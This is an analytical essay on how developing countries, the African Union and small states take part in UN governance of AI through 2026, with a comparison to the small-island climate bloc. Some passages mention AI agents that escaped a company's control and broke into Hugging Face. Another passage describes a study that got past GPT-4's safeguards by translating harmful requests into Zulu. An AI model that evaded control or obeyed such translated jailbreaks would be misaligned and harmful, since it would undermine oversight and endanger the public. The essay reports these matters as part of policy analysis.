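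The Body could only advise, but the UN established two of the institutions it recommended, a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, within a year. Its proposed global fund for AI progressed more slowly.

### Influence on the texts of 2024

American diplomats drafted the Assembly's first resolution on AI, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the American ambassador, said that it "aims to build international consensus on a shared approach" to designing and using AI (Dumas Clarion, 2024). The resolution encourages states to help developing countries gain access to AI. China's resolution in July, which had more than 140 co-sponsors, dealt with skills and infrastructure in developing countries. It also called for a business environment free of discrimination, which matches China's complaint about American export controls.

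The two leading AI powers were competing for developing countries' support, which probably gave those countries some influence over both resolutions. But neither resolution limits what a company may build or covers military AI.

That September, governments adopted a broad agreement called the Pact for the Future and, with it, the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to creating the Panel and the Dialogue. Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, tried at the last moment to amend the Pact. African states had helped to negotiate it, and the Republic of the Congo, speaking for them, moved that the Assembly should not consider the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to seven.

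Two months later, the committee that handles development considered a draft on information technology for sustainable development, according to the UN's *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*. It voted 107 to 57 against a United States proposal to restore a reference that used language from the Compact, and 100 to 66 against a European Union proposal to restore references to international law. The committee then approved the draft without a vote.

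Developing countries are evidently numerous enough to keep out wording that every government had accepted shortly before. This gives them real power over a text, but the text was about digital development, and no AI company had to change its plans because of it.

### What the Panel may do

Under the August 2025 resolution, the Scientific Panel reviews research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects and summarises it in an annual report for the Dialogue. It can also publish shorter briefs, as it did on the OpenAI agents in September 2026. It cannot inspect companies, demand access to models or order a pause, and its remit excludes military uses. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The co-chairs are Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist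 who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that the Panel and Dialogue would "provide every country a seat at the table", according to the UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Strictly, only the Dialogue does this. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), which carries a UN statement, says that Panel members serve in a personal capacity and are independent of any government. An African scientist on the Panel therefore doesn't represent her government.

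Africa's seven seats are 17.5% of the total, close to its share of the world's population (about 19%) but well below its share of UN member states (28%). Proportionality would matter more if members voted on policy. On a scientific body, wide membership probably helps mainly by making it more likely that someone will notice missing evidence, such as how a model performs in Hausa or how a data centre affects a town's water supply.

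### The vote on the Panel

The General Assembly approved the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries. The other 72 member states did not vote.

Lauren Lovelace, an adviser at the American mission, called the Panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate. She said the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also said the process for selecting the Panel's members had been opaque. Guterres said he had chosen the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, after reviews by the UN's telecommunications agency, its cultural agency UNESCO and its office for digital technologies.

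Lovelace's argument about authoritarian influence doesn't fit the Panel well, because the Panel can't order anyone to do anything. It is a reasonable objection to a world regulator that could order American companies to stop training a model. Her complaint about transparency is stronger, since an applicant or a government could reasonably want to know why one candidate beat another.

The vote also showed the limits of American power in the Assembly, since the United States couldn't prevent the Panel's appointment. However, the Panel can't make the US government or American companies cooperate with it.

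### Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegates from about 170 countries had collected their badges, according to one moderator in a UN transcript. The UN statement in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) acknowledges that countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most of the existing rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. It claims that the Dialogue corrects this imbalance by giving every government an equal seat. That claim is too strong, because the Dialogue makes no binding rules and so cannot change the existing ones.

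Before the meeting, governments, companies, academics and civil society groups sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most of the others put safety first. A ministry with no one who can evaluate a model needs trained staff before it can do much about safety, so governments may not be less concerned about danger than the other groups. Respondents chose whether to write in, so the ranking is not a representative poll.

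Marc-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy, said that some individuals are now worth more than nations and asked the meeting to share AI's benefits more fairly. He said that poorer countries could not even aspire to develop AI the way the largest economies do, and he wanted cheaper systems suited to local needs. In the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a speaker from the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to Latin American and Caribbean governments, argued that the region could keep control of its data and infrastructure through cooperation, without every country building everything alone.

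Estonia's president, Alar Karis, offered a different approach. His country was too small to build its own AI platform for schools, so it worked with OpenAI and Google, which made one that discusses questions with pupils instead of simply answering them. Estonia got a platform suited to its needs but no power over frontier AI development. It is also a rich country with an unusually digital government, and the companies might be less interested in working with a poorer state of the same size.

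UN agencies used the meeting to present an online catalogue of their AI work, partly in response to the demand for capacity-building. UNESCO's representative counted 623 projects, of which only 87 (14%) involved more than one agency. Software tools and research were far more common than training. The catalogue helps officials who don't know which agency to call, but it doesn't provide the computing power and money that many governments want.

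The Dialogue's formal product is a summary written by its co-chairs, Estonia and El Salvador. Delegations do not negotiate it line by line, so governments cannot block any of its wording and do not have to act on it. A UN Environment Programme official pointed out that the agenda for the session on AI's implications listed social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions but not the environment.

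Civil society groups wanted much more from the summary. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions asked for a precautionary approach to developing AI, international work on legal liability, and bans or moratoria on some systems, including those that meaningfully increase the threat from biological and nuclear weapons. They also complained that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly, that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented, and that people from the Global South needed help getting visas to attend.

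### The September debates

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Four years earlier, only five delegations raised it. The count includes speeches with any view of AI, including one in which Trump compared fears about it to what he considers failed predictions about climate change. Guterres also compared AI to climate change but drew the opposite conclusion, describing both as questions about who has power. John Briceño, prime minister of Belize, accepted that AI could improve public services but warned that it could leave developing countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere", The Straits Times reported.

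The Security Council has discussed AI several times since 2023. At a UN debate in September 2025, Panama called for international rules to ensure equal access and effective regulation, and African leaders warned of digital colonialism. That December, France, Slovenia, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. All four are European, and their statement does not commit the Council's other eleven members.

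The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the Council's first devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman and Bengio wanted international systems for reporting AI incidents. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to test frontier models and verify commitments.

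These proposals would help developing countries more than another general declaration. A state can't respond to a breach it hasn't heard about, as Australia found. But developing countries had written none of the proposals, though they could comment on them. The outside speakers were Bengio, who works in Montreal, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which are all American companies.

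They did have some power in the Council that day. Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia held seven of its 15 seats. Together they could have blocked any resolution by withholding their votes, because the other eight members would have been one vote short of the nine required. That power helps countries that want to prevent action, but those that want the Council to restrain AI companies need both Washington and Beijing to allow it.

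### The American refusal and the Chinese reply

Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX. He said that his government's first responsibility was to make AI benefit American citizens and protect their liberty, and that fast progress was no reason to pause development. Instead, he said, governments should build their own expertise and share good practices. A year earlier, the American delegate had argued that broad regulation stifles innovation, concentrates power and makes tyranny more likely.

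The United States' refusal was also a change of policy. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, a speech to a Council meeting that the United States had called in December 2024, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the Americans for their leadership on AI governance, including the Assembly's first resolution. The policy had changed by 2026 because a new government in Washington was less willing to negotiate, not because developing countries had become less persuasive.

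The American case has merit. Voters in democracies can vote out their national governments, while an international regulator would answer to them only indirectly. But the same concern for democratic accountability gives Bangladeshis, who cannot vote in American elections, a reason to want some say over choices that could expose them to catastrophe.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that "certain major Powers" were trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly. He accused them of forming cliques and pressing other countries to use their technology instead of China's. He said this slowed progress in smaller nations and could leave the world with incompatible systems, and that AI should not become a "rich people's game". He asked countries to support open-source development and join China's governance initiative, and said large technology companies should accept legal regulation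 and public oversight.

The reply is close to what many developing countries say, and it also suits China, whose companies' open-weight models gain users when countries reject dependence on American ones. Beijing gives up little by supporting a UN role, because it could veto any binding limit in the Security Council. A small state could not be confident that the offer included control as well as access unless China accepted limits on its own frontier developers.

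Russia took a position between the two, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. It wanted people to keep control of AI, but with each country deciding on its own controls. It also insisted that international talks be between governments and proceed by consensus, which would let any government delay them.

### A divided majority

Two months later, Russia brought a draft resolution on the Panel and Dialogue to the Assembly's development committee. The draft opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and called for wider access for developing countries, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media, so its description may be flattering. 72news.ru, citing the Russian news agency TASS, reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft and that Brazil, India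 and China voted in favour.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. The Russian reports give 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. By either count, more countries opposed it or abstained than supported it. The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

Among the opponents, the European Union said that the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before its substantive discussions had begun. The United States thought that the text favoured particular technologies. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its concerns as mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate anything.

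Developing countries were divided in their votes on the draft. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating, using and governing AI. Mexico supported the draft but wanted the existing mandates of the Panel and Dialogue respected. Paraguay voted against it. Zambia, which had helped lead the negotiations on the Compact, abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

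The vote shows that the G77's 134 members are not a dependable bloc on AI. It doesn't measure how many countries want more say over the technology, because a government could share Cuba's aims and still dislike a Russian text. The Assembly could fix the problem Zambia raised by funding a plane ticket and a few weeks of preparation for each of the poorest delegations, which would cost very little compared with a data centre.

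### Decisions about frontier development

No company is known to have cancelled, delayed or changed a frontier model because of a developing country's vote or speech at the UN. The important restrictions of 2026 came instead from Anthropic, which chose to hold back Mythos, and from the American government, which imposed the June licensing order.

Expecting much sooner would be unfair, because by late November the Panel had been in place for less than ten months and the Dialogue had met once. Their influence can also be indirect. If a Panel brief persuades an American senator or a Chinese regulator to require better isolation for AI agents, a UN institution will have affected frontier development without anyone voting on it.

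Incident reporting would be an early test of whether the equal seat in Geneva makes a practical difference. If an AI agent broke into systems in the United States and Vanuatu on the same day, a rule requiring the company to tell both governments within 48 hours would be of practical use to Vanuatu. The seat would have made no practical difference if the US government heard in two days and Vanuatu's in two months.

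### Whether smaller groups would work better

Some people think developing countries should worry less about representation, because a universal forum is too slow to protect anybody. The Stimson Center points out that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and that AI changes faster than diplomats can agree. Governments promised a scientific panel in the Compact, and the panel's preliminary report came 21 months later.

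The situation is worse for military AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding ban on weapons that kill without human control to be in place by 2026. In November 2026, 72news.ru reported that UN discussions on regulating AI weapons had been postponed until 2028.

The Panel's own record is mixed. Setting it up took most of those 21 months, but once it existed, it published its brief on the Hugging Face attack about two months after the event. Scientists chosen from many countries can evidently work reasonably quickly, and the slow part is getting governments to agree on what to do.

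A small group can sometimes agree much faster. In July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks in Moscow to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, after years of wider negotiations had failed. Radioactive fallout declined around the world, so people in countries that had no part in the talks benefited too. But France and China stayed out. France kept testing in the atmosphere over the Pacific until 1974, and the islanders there had little say in the treaty or the tests.

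The equivalent for AI would be an agreement between the United States and China, perhaps with a few others. They control most of the compute, have the experts and could check each other's largest projects more easily than 193 governments could. The Center on International Cooperation describes the September 2026 US-China arrangement on AI incidents as a narrow deal, and suggests that the UN might eventually connect such deals with the work of other coalitions.

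Whether such a group would protect everyone depends on how much risk its members are willing to accept. Two countries like State A, with its break-even point of 50%, could both be satisfied with precautions that cut the risk from 40% to 20%. This would halve the risk to State B as well, but leave it at about ten times State B's own limit of roughly 2%. State B would therefore have good reason to welcome the deal and to want a part in negotiating the next one.

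## The African Union strategy and African positions on AI risk

Governments gain more from taking part in the negotiations if they have already agreed on what to ask for. The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, has been working towards a common position on AI since 2019, when a committee meeting in Egypt asked for one. The main result so far is the AU's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), a plan for using AI to develop African economies. It covers a wide range of risks but has almost nothing on catastrophe.

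### Drafting, timetable and money

The AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, prepared the strategy under Amani Abou-Zeid, then its commissioner for infrastructure and energy. UNESCO gave technical support, and regional bodies, other UN agencies and outside experts contributed. The AU's Executive Council, which consists mainly of foreign ministers, adopted the text in Accra in July 2024.

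The strategy has five focus areas: using AI for development, reducing its risks, building infrastructure and skills, cooperating within Africa and abroad, and attracting investment. Only one of the fifteen action areas within them, on technical standards, is mainly about making AI systems safe and secure. This may be partly because an infrastructure department was in charge of the strategy.

The AU planned to spend 2025 and 2026 on preparation, such as writing rules, helping members with national strategies and raising money. It would then review progress in 2027 and start the core projects in 2028. The plan ends in 2030, which leaves at most three years for those projects.

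The strategy has no overall budget. The AU wanted most of the investment to come from African governments and companies, so that the continent would control its own AI, but it conceded that African companies were investing very little. It also planned to ask foreign governments, companies and charities for money, and to create a regional fund for responsible AI.

### Risk in the strategy

The strategy's main list of risks begins with environmental harm, including data centres' use of electricity and fresh water. It also includes biased systems, loss of privacy, lost jobs and wider gaps between men and women. The AU also worries that foreign AI systems could weaken national sovereignty, help people manipulate elections and misrepresent indigenous knowledge.

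A separate passage in the AU strategy on safety and security covers cyberattacks, fraud, illegal surveillance and the use of AI in critical infrastructure and weapons. Its categories come from an annex to a British government paper on frontier AI. The main paper also discusses humans losing control of AI, but the AU passage does not include this.

The most dangerous scenario in the strategy is accidental escalation. An AI system wrongly predicts an attack, so one side prepares for war. The other side sees this and prepares too, which makes the first side more alarmed. Such a spiral between nuclear powers could kill millions of people, but the AU does not consider that case.

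Neither passage mentions human extinction or loss of control. Existential risk comes up in a recommendation about diplomacy, that the AU Commission lead Africa's participation in debates on AI governance and AI's "future planetary and existential risks". The AU doesn't explain what these risks are or what African diplomats should ask for in these debates.

An older African text comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk. According to the African Union, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states in 2021 to maintain human control over AI and to make this a principle of human rights law. Such a principle would restrict how a government uses AI, but it wouldn't help much if a foreign company lost control of its own system.

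The strategy proposes an independent ethics board to review applications from research groups that plan to build new, large-scale AI systems with significant potential effects on African societies. Taken literally, the proposal covers frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but the AU has no power to make American companies apply. African governments could refuse to buy from companies that don't apply, though they are probably too small a market for the threat to work.

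Catastrophe is nearly absent from the strategy, but this is weak evidence that African governments think it unlikely. Development plans naturally concentrate on problems that the planners can do something about, and the AU adopted this one two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The near-absence is better evidence of the governments' priorities. They could argue that it is unfair to have catastrophic risk imposed on them, but in the strategy they complain mostly about their share of the gains, their lack of influence and more immediate dangers.

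### The Kigali declaration and its $60 billion

In April 2025, at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Rwanda, ministers and officials signed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The published list of signatories includes 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital technology. *AI is not Africa's savior*, published by the American think tank Brookings, puts the number of countries at 49. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is not on the published list, but this probably had little to do with AI, as it had broken off diplomatic relations with Rwanda that January.

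The declaration has less detail on risk than the AU strategy. The signatories promised safeguards against harm and endorsed a panel of African scientists to study AI's risks and opportunities. They also referred to the outcomes of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and its successors in Seoul and Paris. Through that reference, many governments that never signed the Bletchley Declaration indirectly acknowledged its warning about catastrophic harm, but they did not repeat the warning or promise to act on it.

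Most of the text is about skills, data, computing power and markets. Its best-known promise is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, about $40 for each person in Africa, with money from governments, companies and charities. The news site allAfrica reported that the summit's aims included lifting 11 million people out of poverty and creating 500,000 jobs a year by 2030.

The $60 billion is a target, and the declaration doesn't specify who will pay, how much or when. Brookings noted that governments had not been fully transparent about what happened to the funding commitments made alongside earlier AI declarations.

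In 2026, a year after Kigali, the AU was still asking its Commission to speed up the creation of an African Fund for AI. It didn't say whether this was the same fund proposed in Kigali. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, one-sixtieth of the Kigali target. That money could pay for useful projects, but it wouldn't provide the African-funded independence the AU wanted. Neither the declaration nor the AU's request gives a figure for money paid.

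### The Peace and Security Council

The AU's 15-member Peace and Security Council is responsible for preventing and managing conflicts, so it has more reason than an infrastructure department to consider the dangers of AI. It held its first meeting on AI in June 2024. In its *Communiqué* (2024), the council asked African states to argue for equal access to AI and called for a global compact on the technology. Many of its requests to the AU Commission concerned uses of AI, such as in mediation, cyber defence and early warning of conflicts.

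Ministers returned to the subject in April 2026. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), they expressed concern about cybercrime, disinformation, privacy violations and AI weapons. They also asked for Africa to control its own AI and data, and for policies that support technology transfer and source code disclosure. Source code alone would be of little use for a frontier model, because nobody can run the model without its trained parameters.

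Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, see the April meeting as the start of a move away from early enthusiasm about AI. They work for Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council. The change is partly in tone, since the Council had already asked in 2024 for rules on military AI and for action against false information. Dersso and Habu want the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, data centres' use of energy and water, job losses and biometric surveillance. Their list of gaps doesn't include loss of control over frontier models.

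Both communiqués came before the worst incidents of 2026, so they don't show how African governments reacted to the news that a company's agents had escaped its control.

### Speeches in 2026

Ethiopia's foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, chaired the April meeting. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026), he warned of disinformation, cybercrime and misuse by terrorists, but also called adopting AI a strategic necessity. APA News' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security* reports that Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, told a ministerial meeting of the same Council that Africa needed its own systems for monitoring AI problems, giving early warning and responding quickly. His main concern was manipulated information. The same systems would be useful if an AI agent broke into a ministry, provided its staff could recognise the attack.

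The Congolese statement at the UN Security Council in September is a better test, because it came after the incidents and at a session about the dangers of increasingly capable AI. The foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, asked for a part in writing the rules. She also said that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and that new technology must not reproduce the economic imbalances of previous decades, The Straits Times reported. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has long exported minerals that other countries turn into much more valuable products, so she would understandably expect the same to happen with AI.

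Her reported remarks were about influence and income. Amodei and Altman had come to talk about a danger to humanity, and she used the occasion to object to who was in charge. The two concerns are compatible, since a government that helps write the rules can also ask for stricter safety tests. But Reuters did not report her asking for a pause or compensation.

Later in 2026, AU officials in New York asked governments to include AI threats in their national plans on women, peace and security. Liberata Mulamula, an AU special envoy, said that fabricated images and voices could destroy the reputations of women working for peace, according to iAfrica's *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women to…* (2026). People can already do this harm with cheap software, whether or not frontier models become more dangerous.

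### Whether extinction is a distraction

African researchers disagree about how much attention catastrophic risk deserves. Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who works in the United States, is one of the best-known critics of talk about extinction. In March 2023 she and three co-authors responded to an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months. They argued that fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data.

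This argument has particular force in Africa. Kenyan workers were labelling violent text for a couple of dollars an hour long before any AI agent escaped from a test. If a ministry has only two AI specialists and they study extinction risk, they may not have time to check the software that decides who receives a loan. Their study may also achieve nothing if the ministry can't influence a laboratory in California.

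Other researchers think Africa has too much at stake to leave AI safety to others. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) argues that AI's risks are especially severe in Africa because of fragile institutions, limited infrastructure and dependence on foreign powers. The center's head, Rachel Adams, had contributed to the AU strategy. The center proposes an African AI safety institute and defines safety broadly enough to include deepfakes and lost jobs. In Nairobi, the ILINA Program trains African researchers to work on global catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

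The disagreement is partly about whether African expertise could make a frontier model safer, and there is some evidence that it could. In 2023, researchers at Brown University used ordinary translation software to translate harmful requests into Zulu and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It gave harmful answers about half the time, compared with about 1% in English. Anyone in the world could have used the same trick, so a tester in Durban who found the problem would have protected people in Chicago as well.

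Newer models may have fixed this weakness, but someone has to test them. Testing models in African languages is relatively cheap and serves both sides of the argument, because a model that is easy to misuse in Zulu endangers Zulu speakers now. Staff who can detect and report an intrusion would also be useful whether the attacker was a criminal or a rogue AI agent. The two sides disagree much more over expensive work, such as research on how to train a frontier model that doesn't pursue its own goals. Few African universities have the computers for this research, and it would be hard to justify funding it before the cheaper work.

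### Countries with and without the basics

When the AU adopted its strategy, six of its members had a national strategy devoted to AI: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Others, including Kenya and South Africa, dealt with AI alongside technologies such as blockchain. Kenya published its own AI strategy in March 2025.

These plans reflect different ambitions. Rwanda wants to become Africa's AI laboratory, Egypt wants to build up start-ups and language technology, and Algeria planned a centre of excellence for research. A country where most homes have no electricity starts much further behind. Size doesn't explain the differences very well. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, ranked first in Africa in a 2023 index of government AI readiness that the African Union cites.

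AI infrastructure is scarce across Africa and concentrated in a few places. The continent had 1.8% of the world's larger data centres in 2023, or fewer than two per AU member on average, and they met only about a tenth of its demand. South Africa had 726 of Africa's roughly 2,400 organisations working on AI. A government with data centres and specialists can run an open-weight model on its own territory and get help locally when something goes wrong, while one without them depends on a foreign cloud company for both.

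Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* argues that UN agreements will not be enough without national commitments, including AI strategies. That seems right, but having a strategy doesn't show that a government is interested in catastrophic risk. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign the Bletchley Declaration, and of these only Rwanda had a separate AI strategy by July 2024. The signatures are not a reliable guide to African opinion either, because Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley.

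### Progress by late 2026

The AU has appointed people to its AI work faster than it has finished the documents or secured the money for it. In February 2026 it named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as its champion for AI and digital health. It also has an advisory group on AI, governance, peace and security, chaired by Samson Itodo, who runs a Nigerian civil society organisation. The table shows where the AU's main projects stood when its Peace and Security Council met in April 2026.

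| Project | First requested or proposed | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory group on AI and peace | June 2024 | working |
| Study of AI's effects on peace and development | June 2024 | unfinished |
| Common African Position on AI | June 2024 | unfinished |
| Regional AI fund | July 2024 | not yet set up |
| Continental centre of excellence on AI | April 2026 | Commission asked to explore it |

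The common position is probably the most important of these, and it would cost the least. The Council asked for it "expeditiously", then asked again 22 months later. African delegations went to the Global Dialogue in Geneva without one unless the Commission finished it within three months of the second request. A common position could have set out whether they should ask first for computing power, prompt notice of AI incidents or limits on frontier development.

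Dersso and Habu see a related problem in how many AU bodies have started their own AI initiatives. They want one framework for the whole organisation, based on African human rights and cybersecurity law. The AU's special envoy has since proposed another body, to follow up on AI threats to women in peace work. According to iAfrica, the AU announced no structure, timetable or funding for this body.

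## Small-state diplomacy and the small-island climate precedent

Small islands agreed on a common climate position far sooner than African governments have on AI. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) formed in Geneva in November 1990, before negotiations on a climate treaty began. Its 39 members have around 1% of the world's population and produce less than 1% of global greenhouse gas emissions, yet they got several of their demands into treaties. The alliance is an obvious model for small states that want influence over AI.

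### AOSIS in the climate talks

AOSIS members agreed their positions in advance and usually spoke through one chair, so a country with two delegates didn't have to follow a dozen meetings at once. Their moral claim was easy to understand. The islands had done almost nothing to cause climate change, and some of them could disappear because of it.

The small island states relied on outside organisations for expertise they couldn't afford. Lawyers from FIELD, a small London organisation, advised them and helped draft their proposals. For the science, they used the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main findings the large emitters had also approved.

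The islands also benefited because governments never agreed on voting rules for the climate convention and so take most decisions by consensus. At Copenhagen in 2009, Tuvalu and a few other countries refused to accept a deal that the largest emitters had worked out among themselves, and the conference only "took note" of it. But consensus doesn't give every country a veto. In 2010 the chair overruled Bolivia, and in Dubai in 2023 the chair declared a major decision adopted while the AOSIS negotiators were still outside the room.

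| Year | Agreement | What the islands obtained | Years after AOSIS formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Climate convention | recognition of their vulnerability, but no binding cuts | 2 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | binding cuts for rich countries of about 5% on average | 7 |
| 2007 | Adaptation Fund board | a reserved seat on the board | 17 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | a promise to "pursue efforts" to limit warming to 1.5°C | 25 |
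| 2023 | Loss and damage fund | a working fund, 32 years after Vanuatu submitted an AOSIS proposal for an insurance pool | 33 |

AOSIS often got less than it asked for. In 1994 it proposed that rich countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005, four times the cut they accepted at Kyoto. It did better with the 1.5°C limit, which it demanded in 2009 and the Paris Agreement included in 2015. The Marshall Islands helped by bringing the European Union and larger countries into a coalition during the Paris talks.

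The Adaptation Fund shows how outside expertise could help. At an Oxford seminar in 2007, Tuvalu's ambassador, Enele Sopoaga, argued that the fund needed its own board because it would receive a share of the proceeds from carbon-credit projects, not just donations. Governments created the board four months later, according to Müller's *Nomen est Omen!* Müller directs the programme that ran the seminar, and the timing doesn't prove that the seminar changed anyone's mind. But the seminar gave Sopoaga and four other negotiators the chance to write up a detailed case they could take into the talks.

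The islands had much less influence over emissions themselves. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Emissions might have risen further without AOSIS, but small states hoping to restrain AI companies should not assume that getting their preferred target into a treaty will be enough.

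### Vanuatu's campaign for a court opinion

The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion when the General Assembly asks it a legal question. The opinion is not binding, but no country can block it by refusing to take part. Palau sought an opinion on climate change in 2011 but failed to win enough support. In March 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu revived the idea and wrote to the region's governments.

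Vanuatu took up their campaign and announced in September 2021 that it would seek an opinion. It then recruited a core group of 18 countries, including some much larger ones, to draft the question. When the General Assembly considered the request in March 2023, more than 130 countries were co-sponsoring it and nobody called for a vote. The Court heard 96 states in December 2024 and delivered a unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. The campaign took six years and four months, including almost 28 months after the Assembly's request.

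The Court found that states have duties to protect the climate under both treaties and customary law (rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law), and that these duties vary with each country's circumstances. A state can break the law by failing to regulate private companies, and may then owe reparation if someone can show that the breach caused the damage. The opinion gave Vanuatu far more than it could have obtained by negotiating with the large emitters. Those countries can still ignore it, but campaigners can cite it in national courts.

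Another group of small islands used a quicker route to an international legal opinion. In October 2021, Tuvalu signed a treaty with Antigua and Barbuda creating a commission that could ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an opinion. The Tribunal replied in May 2024 that greenhouse gases count as marine pollution. The two governments didn't need a vote in the General Assembly to start the process, but the Tribunal deals only with the sea, so they couldn't use the same route for AI.

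### What small states have asked for on AI

Small states already have their own organisation, the Forum of Small States, which Singapore helped to set up in 1992. Singapore has chaired it ever since, according to *Our Digital Future* by IMDA, the country's digital development agency and regulator. The Forum's 108 members make up more than half of the UN's membership, but they use it to exchange views and do not negotiate as a bloc. In 2022 they added a branch for digital policy.

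Singapore asked the members what they needed on AI, then worked with Rwanda to compile their answers and experiences into IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024). Members said they lacked money, data and skilled people, and that their markets were too small to give them much say in how AI develops. The Playbook mostly offers examples to copy. Rwanda, which has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, uses a chatbot to help nurses decide who needs urgent care. Switzerland runs a network for sharing supercomputers. The Playbook covers risks such as biased or false output, misinformation and cyberattacks, but not catastrophic risk, and it proposes no limits on frontier models.

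Pacific governments have also focused on AI's benefits. In their comments for the Playbook, Fiji's ambassador in Geneva called AI development crucial for small states, and Papua New Guinea said it planned to use AI first in land management. At the General Assembly in 2025, Tonga welcomed the Global Digital Compact as a chance to strengthen multilateral cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*.

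Caribbean statements in September 2026 came after the OpenAI incidents but dealt mainly with access and ordinary harms. SKN Pulse reported that Saint Kitts and Nevis supports a Caribbean AI task force. According to Times Caribbean's *Grenada Tells UN Small Island States Are “Laboratories of Resilience”*, Grenada asked for rules that protect privacy, security and public trust, and for young people to learn to question the technology as well as use it.

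Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, connected AI to historical inequality and reparatory justice in his General Assembly speech, according to Hipolito (2026) in *Briceño Tells UN "Old Inequalities" Risk Being "Written Into the Code"*. Briceño also warned that badly governed AI could expose critical systems and displace workers, The Straits Times reported.

His approach may be more useful to the Caribbean than a warning about extinction. Since 2014, Caribbean governments have had a joint plan for reparations for slavery and colonialism, and technology transfer is one of its ten points. A claim to AI on those grounds doesn't depend on AI causing a disaster, and most countries could not make such a claim. But a claim to receive AI gives Belize no particular reason to ask anyone to stop building it.

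Singapore spoke much more directly about catastrophic risk. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that AI systems might escape human control or help someone make biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *Singapore at UN warns AI outpacing safeguards amid global risks*. He wanted rigorous testing, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways for people to intervene. He also said halting development was unrealistic because of commercial incentives and competition between the superpowers.

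In a speech to the General Assembly, Costa Rica's foreign minister, André Tinoco (2025), called for a binding treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. He also asked for a precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. Costa Rica therefore has no general objection to stopping an industry before it causes harm, but it did not ask for a similar pause in frontier AI. One likely reason is that an international authority, of which Costa Rica is a member, already controls mining in the deep seabed outside national waters, while no one has that power over AI training.

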